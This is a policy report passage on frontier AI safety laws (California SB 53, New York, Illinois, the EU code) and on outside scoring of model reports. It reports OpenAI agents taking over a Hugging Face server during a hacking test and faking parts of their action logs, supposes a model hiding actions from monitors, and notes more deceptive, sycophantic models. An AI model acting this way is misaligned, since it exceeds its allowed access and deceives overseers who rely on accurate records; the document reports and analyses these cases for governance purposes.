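Only this last category might fit the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents took over an internal server, and some of them faked parts of the record of their actions. They were taking a test of hacking ability that wasn't designed to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it did count, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it traced the break-in to its agents. OpenAI announced the break-in publicly on 21 July, so the deadline would have made little difference in this case.

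The Medicare breach is a harder case for supporters of the law. On the published facts, it was probably not a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the agent bypassed the portal's controls rather than OpenAI's. OpenAI could therefore wait 29 days after recording it without missing any Californian deadline. Even when an incident does qualify, SB 53 requires developers to notify the authorities but places no general duty on them to tell the victim.

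### Redactions, false statements and employees

A developer may redact a required document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These explanations give readers more information than the unexplained redaction in Anthropic's February risk report. But no official approves redactions beforehand, and the public has no procedure for challenging them.

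The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Anthropic's public sentence about the pace of its research, which includes the words "but not yet by a factor of 2", shows how hard the first ban would be to apply. The attorney general would have to show that the sentence misled readers about catastrophic risk and that the good-faith exemption did not apply, even though the sentence was literally defensible.

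Employees may be the best source of evidence for enforcing SB 53. The law protects staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or the responsible people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

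The special protections don't cover an engineer who comes across a problem outside their job, though California's general whistleblower law may. The special protections also don't cover telling a journalist.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

### What New York and Illinois change

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her memo on the deal. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes brought New York's law much closer to California's.

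California and New York now share their main definitions and require the same report on release day. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law mostly on speed and supervision. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second trigger, a company could delay the deadline by putting off its determination. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the company approaches it.

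New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office must approve any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer sets its own. The office can make rules, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as information after an incident. Large developers must file a statement identifying their major owners and contacts, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. The penalty rises to $3 million for a repeat violation. The act has no whistleblower section of its own.

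Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It has the same penalties as New York's law, a similar filing that developers must renew every year, and whistleblower protections like California's. It also has New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form, to help people verify claims about models. This improves on both earlier laws, and would let researchers compare many releases automatically if the summaries contain comparable information.

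Illinois's filing and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and its duty to publish a framework begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will also require an annual outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires, starting in January 2028.

### The European model report

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has *systemic risk* (the potential for large-scale harm across the EU) if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company that provides such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

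These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice showing how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show compliance another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter is the relevant one for the largest models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter's minimum standard goes "far beyond current industry practices".

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to follow their own frameworks and also to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market. A signatory must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It can continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

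The code also sets rules for how the company makes that judgement. For the main categories of risk, the European Commission text requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must leave a safety margin in case, for example, tests understate a model's ability or someone gets around its safeguards. At least once a year, it must also review whether it has followed its own framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them. If OpenAI had been doing such a review when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have had to address the disputed row of its table in writing.

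Signatories record the results in a Safety and Security Model Report. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a signatory must give this report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting the model on the market. The report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks. It must also justify the decision to proceed and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, and OpenAI's public account of its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

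The public gets much less, because a signatory has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The code sets no deadline for the summaries comparable to California's release-day rule. A company could reasonably conclude that a model adding little to existing risks needs no public summary.

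The European Union comes closer to requiring outside testing than any of the three states. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified independent evaluators must assess the model for systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model comparable to another that the company has already shown to be safe enough. This avoids repeating expensive work on small updates, but the company makes the comparison itself. The second applies if the company cannot secure suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The effect of this exception depends on what counts as reasonable, since a company that offers a week's access on poor terms may well find no evaluator willing to accept.

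After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, unless it is comparable to a safer model. The access must cover the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This protection would limit what a company could do about an unwelcome finding, though it would not guarantee that the evaluator is invited back.

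The European Union sets shorter deadlines than California for reporting serious incidents. According to BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack on Hugging Face fits the description of a serious cybersecurity breach far more easily than it fits any of the four categories in California's SB 53.

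The Commission could not enforce these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's $1 million.

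### Who sees what

The table sets out the duties of large developers, and for the EU those of companies that have signed the code.

| Place | Public | Regulator only | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework; transparency report by release day | Internal-use risk summaries every three months; incident reports within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; attorney general can sue |
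| New York, from 2027 | As California, with a more detailed framework; a list of developers that have filed | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which can add rules; attorney general can sue |
| Illinois, from 2027 | As California, with machine-readable summaries; framework and redacted audit report from 2028 | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | State emergency agency and attorney general; an outside auditor from 2028 |
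| European Union | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary | Full framework and model report; reports of serious incidents, the most urgent within two days | AI Office, which can demand information and access to the model; independent evaluators |

The American state laws require developers to disclose more to the public than EU law does, but EU law requires them to disclose more to the regulator than any of the state laws do. A company that operates in both places may have to write a detailed argument for the EU regulator, yet can publish only a few paragraphs for the public in California. The state laws allow it to publish the longer version.

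### One release under these rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its staff start using the model on 1 March 2027. The company gives 200 business customers a preview in May, releases the model in the United States and Europe in June, and changes the model in August.

The public learns nothing in March. If the company assesses the risks of using the model internally, as its framework should lead it to do, it will send a summary to California and New York with its next quarterly batch. If the last batch went out at the end of February, the states may not hear about the model until the end of May, after staff have used it for three months. The Commission should hear sooner, because the company has to notify it that the model qualifies. Under the code, the company must finalise its framework within four weeks of that notice and then give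 the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The company can still hold the full model report until the European launch.

Whether a transparency report is due when the May preview begins depends on whether the preview counts as deploying the model. Under the state laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, regardless of the number of users or whether the release is called a preview. Access primarily for developing or evaluating the model is exempt. If the 200 businesses pay for the model and rely on it for their work, the company would have difficulty arguing that the preview is an evaluation, and its report is due on the first day. If the company has instead asked twenty laboratories to look for weaknesses, no report is due yet. A free preview whose users do real work and also send in comments might or might not be exempt, because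 the laws contain no test for identifying the primary purpose.

Google called its launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but anyone could use the model, so it would clearly have counted as a release. The same launch today would require a report that day if the model had passed the computing threshold.

By the June launch, the developer must have published the transparency report and given the AI Office the European model report. A developer that published its transparency report in May might argue that it doesn't need to publish another, since the model is no longer new. It would be unwise to rely on that argument if the developer had changed the model or its safeguards between the May report and the June launch.

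The August change is the hardest to predict because a substantially modified model needs a new transparency report at release, but each company's framework describes how it decides what is substantial. If the change makes the model more flattering, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did, without changing its dangerous abilities, the company could probably release it without a new report. If the change makes the model much better at hacking, a framework that treats it as minor would be hard to defend. In Europe, the company would have to revise its model report if the change undermined its argument that the risks were acceptable.

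Now suppose that on 10 July staff discover the model hiding actions from the company's monitors during ordinary work, which plainly meets the definition of a critical safety incident. The company must report it to New York and Illinois by 13 July and to California by 25 July. Customers have no right to be told. The incident should appear, without the company's name, in annual reports from California and New York in January 2028 and from Illinois by January 2029. Because there are only a handful of large developers, officials may have to leave out many details to keep those reports anonymous.

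### The first year in practice

The most thorough study so far of California's law, SB 53, is *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published on 10 November 2026. Scott Singer led the writing. The report presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. The law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and relies on public bodies to check their claims.

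As written, SB 53 does more to require disclosure than to let the state verify what developers disclose. It gives California no express power to test a model or to inspect a developer's records before suing. The Carnegie report acknowledges that the work is unfinished and recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats some basic questions as unresolved, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

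The report discloses that one of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and that a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These job changes show how few people specialise in the subject and how easily they move between companies and the bodies that oversee them, but they don't discredit the analysis.

John Bailey reached a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), published by AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

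Enforcement is difficult to judge from outside. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which is still the best-known complaint under SB 53. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one about Hugging Face or Medicare. California's first annual reports on incidents and on whistleblowers are due in January 2027. Until then, an absence of public cases could mean that companies are complying, that officials are investigating privately, or that nobody is checking.

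The same caution applies in Europe, where the Commission's powers were less than four months old in late November 2026. The Commission can ask a company for information without announcing the request, and the model reports that would prompt such a request are not public.

The most visible effect of the law so far is that OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate frameworks for regulators. California sets no minimum standard for a framework's thresholds or safeguards, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

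### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Trump administration prefers a single federal law to separate state laws. Congress can impose one through *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the campaign for a moratorium continued.

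Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers sell the same model everywhere and shouldn't have to satisfy a different authority in each state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* cites the 72-hour deadline as one way New York has created another distinct standard. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard. The texts of the laws support that view, because their definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are nearly identical, and a company that meets the strictest deadline meets them all. The burden would grow if New York's office used its power to add requirements that the other states did not share.

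California and New York can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois can do the same, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. A federal law that met these conditions would reduce duplication without lowering the standard.

If Congress instead barred states from regulating frontier models and put nothing in place of their rules, American developers would again have no legal duty to publish a report at release. Outsiders would have to rely on the old pledges, which set no deadline. The definition of an incident would also matter. If Congress adopted the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for structured testing and made the federal rule replace state rules, a developer would not have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face attack to any state.

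### Vagueness, secrets and paperwork

Critics can fairly call the required content vague. A developer could publish one bland paragraph on each of California's ten subjects and claim to have complied. The European code is longer but relies on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that it calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means, and that evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

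Bailey's point about the speed of change is a good reason not to specify testing methods in a statute. A statute that had named particular benchmarks in 2025 would now require scores on tests that are too easy for the best models. But the speed of change is a poor reason not to require facts that apply to any test, such as the number of prompts, the model version and whether safeguards were on. A rule requiring those facts would not go out of date when the tests did. New York's office could probably add one under its existing powers.

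Companies worry, as Anthropic did over METR's report, that publishing too much will reveal their methods to rivals. Readers worry that companies will use trade secret claims to hide embarrassing information. The European arrangement addresses the companies' concern by giving the full document to an official who must protect it. It helps readers only if they trust the official to read the document closely and act on it. In California, no official routinely receives the unredacted version of a public report, so a false trade secret claim is unlikely to be discovered unless an employee reports it or the attorney general sues.

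The complaint about paperwork is most convincing in Europe. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* warns that the code's instructions on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes. Industry critics also objected that the draft code's demands on behalf of evaluators went well beyond existing practice. These costs are real, but they fall on a few companies that can afford them, and developers can reuse much of the work. California, for example, accepts an ordinary system card, and METR (2025) has put a sample framework, based mainly on the European code, into the public domain for anyone to adapt.

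For the largest developers, the extra writing takes little work compared with the testing they say they already do. A company that has assessed a model before releasing it should find the assessment easy to summarize, so difficulty writing the summary may mean that the assessment wasn't done. A deadline on release day is useful partly because it reveals a missing assessment before the model has millions of users.

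## Scoring the reports from outside: transparency indexes and reporting standards

A careful reader can check without the company's help whether a system card was late and whether it gives the facts needed to interpret its figures. They can also compare it with the previous card to see what the company has stopped reporting. They can't tell whether the tests happened as described. Several groups now make these checks systematically and publish scores. Scores for the same company can differ greatly because the groups count different things.

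### How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to grade safety practices as a whole. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. This fourth edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The table leaves out two of those domains, current harms and governance.

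| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | F | D |
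| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's staff first collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on subjects that companies seldom write about, such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and internal deployment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey.

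Staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets, with a column for each company. On tests of a model's ability to automate AI research, for example, the sheet describes what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta tested and has "Not Mentioned" for the other five. Seven outside experts in machine learning and governance read the sheets and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they were assigned. The institute turned the letters into numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and so on), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores.

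Comparing the companies revealed gaps that a reader of one card might miss. None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial on the model under review. Anthropic had run such trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on its successor, Opus 4.7. The reviewers also found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to internal use, saying that the testing finished after "some period of broad internal use".

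The institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of these documents. They cover how a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what safeguards it plans, and who has the authority to enforce the policy. Only five of the nine companies have published a framework. Reviewers complained that even the published frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google doesn't make clear who could stop a deployment against the executives' wishes.

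xAI has a framework, but reviewers found that it names nobody with authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. They gave it a D, only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework at all. That seems a fair way to treat a threshold that nobody has to enforce.

### What the averages hide

The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. This lets an expert give little credit for signing a pledge, and makes it harder for companies to raise their grades by meeting the easy indicators. But reviewers can also grade the same evidence differently, or agree on a grade for different reasons.

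Suppose one reviewer cares most about outside testing and gives a company a B, while another cares most about uplift trials and gives it a D. The company averages a C, the same as a company that gets a C from both reviewers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain would show how much they disagreed without naming anyone.

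Small choices can also change the final letters. The institute's table appears to award a letter only when the score reaches that letter's full value. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 earns a C, although the institute calls the same score a C+ in its text. Rounding each score to the nearest letter would have moved six of the nine companies up a step, giving Anthropic a B- and raising xAI and DeepSeek from a fail to a D-. Even without rounding, if one reviewer had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in a single domain, that would have been about enough for a C+.

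Comparing editions requires similar care. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and its grade dropped from D to F. Over the same period, the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, a new reviewer joined the panel, and xAI did not return the survey for the first time since the first edition. Its practices may well have got worse, but part of the fall could come from the new indicators and the unreturned survey.

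The companies' ranking is more reliable than their letter grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score well above Meta, which scores well above the rest. The 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to matter.

### Stanford's index of what companies disclose

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was designed to get developers to share more about how they build and deploy their models. A Stanford-led team scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose, whether or not it reflects well on them. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, its properties and release, and its use and effects in the world.

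*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

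The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the decline, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators could explain the small losses, but they are a less convincing explanation for Meta's and Mistral's, since the other companies were scored on the same indicators. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to publish. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

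The earlier rise was also partly due to a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to write reports for the index. Those reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Companies that prepare their own reports still score considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding to it.

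The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. The last two matter most after release, but companies generally say little about them. OpenAI's weekly figures on users in distress are an exception, and Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies disclose more. Companies disclose far more about their pre-release tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

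Stanford's separate *AI Index 2026*, an annual survey of the AI field, found that few developers report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover topics such as bias and truthfulness. A reader can't tell from a missing result alone whether the company skipped the test or ran it and didn't publish the score.

### STREAM and the reporting of a single test

An index can record that a company reported a biological-weapons test without asking whether anyone could interpret the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for that more detailed job. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and limited the first version to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

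- what threat the test relates to, and what score would cause concern
- how many questions it has, and how people or software grade the answers
- which model version took it, with which safeguards and with what help
- the results, with the number of runs and the uncertainty
- how human experts or another comparison group performed
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind

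The last group also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed about them. Companies seldom volunteer either fact. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update only after releasing it and finding that it made the model too flattering.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every test in a report, they marked each relevant criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Partial credit required a minimum set of facts, and full credit required most of a longer list. Two of them usually scored each test separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment. All three had helped write the standard,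 and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently.

The o3 report shows why one of these criteria matters. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions written by the non-profit SecureBio about problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on it, so o3 appeared no better at virology. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must pick all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The version OpenAI used may have been too easy to separate the two models.

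STREAM asks developers to describe the format of a test and flag any departure from the usual method. OpenAI did state the format, but it didn't warn readers that the format could hide an improvement. In OpenAI's defence, SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test, ProtocolQA.

Google's report had a different gap because it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. That is much more worrying than an improvement over earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues point out that one comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

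No test in any of the three reports met more than 11 of the comparison's 23 criteria even partially, and the best test in Google's report met five. A report that copied the best practice from each company would have met 16 at least partially, so the companies could improve a good deal by borrowing from each other. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for its virology result, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores.

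All three companies failed the same seven criteria. None published a sample question, fully described how it had prompted the model, or specified what results would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but without an example readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for planning. Companies have a security reason to withhold most such questions, but they can publish one with the dangerous part blacked out. STREAM also gives companies credit for sensitive details they withhold from the public if an independent party has seen the details and vouches for them.

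The three reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Their scores shouldn't be taken to describe the much longer reports of 2026.

### Scoring by machine

Experts can apply STREAM to a handful of reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a system that covers thousands of models but examines each less closely. The software gathers scores from existing databases, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and combines each score with what is known about how the test was run. It then flags missing documentation and missing settings needed to repeat the test, and indicates whether the developer or an outsider reported the score and whether two scores are comparable.

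Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in just over half the cases. Readers therefore have good reason to treat a single score as approximate.

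These figures depend on what the databases recorded as well as what the companies published. A setting that a developer published may be missing from the database, and two scores can differ because the testers used different prompts, even if neither made a mistake. STREAM is better for judging whether one biological test supports a claim about risk. Reuel and colleagues' system is better for finding patterns across the industry, and it requires less work from developers because it reuses what they have already published.

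Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) also automated the grading in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They first read the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. They then listed the subjects that every developer should cover, giving the most weight to safety tests (25%) and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks (20%).

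For each subject, the software searches the web and passes what it finds to three language models. Each labels the subject as documented in detail, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. Documentation of deceptive behaviour was the weakest area, with the 50 models losing 148 of a possible 200 points (four per model).

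The method takes little enough work to repeat every week, which a panel of professors could not do. But some of the scoring weights are odd. A developer gets four points for describing a model's architecture and one for reporting red-teaming results. The method has no separate entry for who tested the model from outside or who approved the release, so a company can score well while leaving out most of what a reader needs to judge its review.

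### Three scores for xAI

xAI's record exposes the difference between these methods. In the AI Transparency Atlas it is among the leaders, at about 80%. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, joint last, and Future of Life Institute gave it an F.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August, when the model had been in public use for weeks. It did better with Grok 4.1 in November, whose card covers biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, deception and sycophancy. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed this card and noted its attention to refusals, attacks on the safeguards and dual-use risks. These subjects carry many of the points in their scheme, which probably explains the high score.

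The Future of Life Institute used the same card as evidence and found little detail under its headings. The results on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity take up about two pages. The card assigns the model no risk level, has nothing on automating AI research, and gives few details of how xAI tried to bring out the model's full abilities. One reviewer wrote of "gaping holes". The reviewers also had evidence from outside the card, such as reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. A score based only on xAI's safety documents would not reflect those reports.

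The card did candidly report that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and more sycophantic than the model before it. Publishing this result should raise xAI's score on a transparency index, while the result itself should lower the model's score on a safety index. A reader who quotes either score for xAI therefore needs to say whether it measures transparency or safety.

Later Grok models are harder to assess. *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website that turns developers' model cards into trading cards, includes only one xAI card, for Grok 4.6, from August 2026. It has nine for OpenAI and seven for Anthropic. The site covers only a selection of cards, so xAI may have published others. It has just two entries for Google DeepMind, whose own index lists 28 for Gemini.

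### Why page counts mislead

The simplest way to score a report is by its length, which caused an argument in 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 has 77, and Google's for Gemini 3 has 26. By page count, Anthropic looks about four times as open as OpenAI and twelve times as open as Google.

The page count depends first on which documents are included. Google's account of Gemini 4 Argon is 14 pages long if only the card is counted and 231 with the separate safety report. Free Systems gives a word count for GPT-6 Astra's card, which it lists at 28,000. Counting words removes the effect of wide margins and large charts, but the total still depends on which documents are included.

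Length is also a poor guide to quality once a report is reasonably full. In the evidence that Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, the section on biological and chemical risks is 19 pages long in Meta's Muse Spark report, 11 in Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 and eight in OpenAI's for GPT-5.5. Yet Meta got a D+ for risk assessment, while the other two got a C+. That grade covers more than this section, so it doesn't prove that Meta's 19 pages were worse.

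Page count is more informative for short cards than for long ones. Two pages can't hold the methods, results, uncertainty and human comparisons for a set of weapons and hacking tests, so a very short card is a reliable sign that something is missing. With longer cards, a reader learns more by checking for particular facts. One line giving the number of questions, the model version, the safeguards and the human score is more useful than several pages of general description. Extra length can even help a company hide a bad result, since fewer people will read as far as page 250.

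### Whether the scores reward safety

The main objection to these schemes is that they reward companies for disclosure, which isn't the same as safety. IBM is the clearest example. It topped the transparency index in December 2025 with a score of 95, when it still wasn't among the twelve companies known to have published a frontier safety framework. A company could also get full marks for describing a poor test in great detail.

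Most of the scorers accept the distinction between good reporting and safety. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM judges the quality of reporting, not of the tests or the conclusions. They argue that nobody can criticise a test they can't understand, so good reporting is necessary for judging safety, though it doesn't prove that a model is safe. That is a good answer as long as nobody presents a reporting score as a safety score, which is easy to do once the scores are ranked.

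The second half of the objection is that companies will write their reports to raise their scores. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could concentrate on the sections with the most points. They reply that their software requires specific details, that three models judging content are harder to fool than a check for headings, and that selective disclosure will stand out when readers compare companies over time. The first two replies address empty paragraphs but do little about a specific account of an easy test, and xAI's 80% suggests that a thin card can still score well.

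Scorers want companies to publish some information in order to raise their scores. Companies did this in 2024, and readers gained new facts whatever the motive. Criteria are harder to exploit when a company can meet them only by publishing something useful and checkable, such as a sample size or an expert score, than when they reward a statement of intent. The Future of Life Institute includes a few criteria that reward intent, such as whether a company has signed the Seoul commitments, though its reviewers can choose to ignore those criteria.

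The Future of Life Institute can better answer the charge that it rewards only disclosure, because its reviewers also consider benchmark results, lawsuits and reported harm. But if reviewers lower a company's grade for incidents they know about, a company that keeps an incident quiet gets a better grade than one that discloses it. The institute says it can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't always tell whether a company has poor practices or merely publishes little about them.

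The summer edition suffered from this almost immediately. By 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, Gemini's break-ins had already happened, Anthropic had begun the tests that led to its own, and OpenAI had seen its first warning sign, but the public knew about none of these events. The reviewers ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first, second and third, and gave all three their highest marks for risk assessment.

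## Audits and evaluators placed inside the companies

Outside scorers can't look inside the companies, and the evaluators who got inside in 2026 were invited. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI had already described its external testing as "inviting external experts to test our frontier models".

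*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must rest on deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring or judging how well something works.

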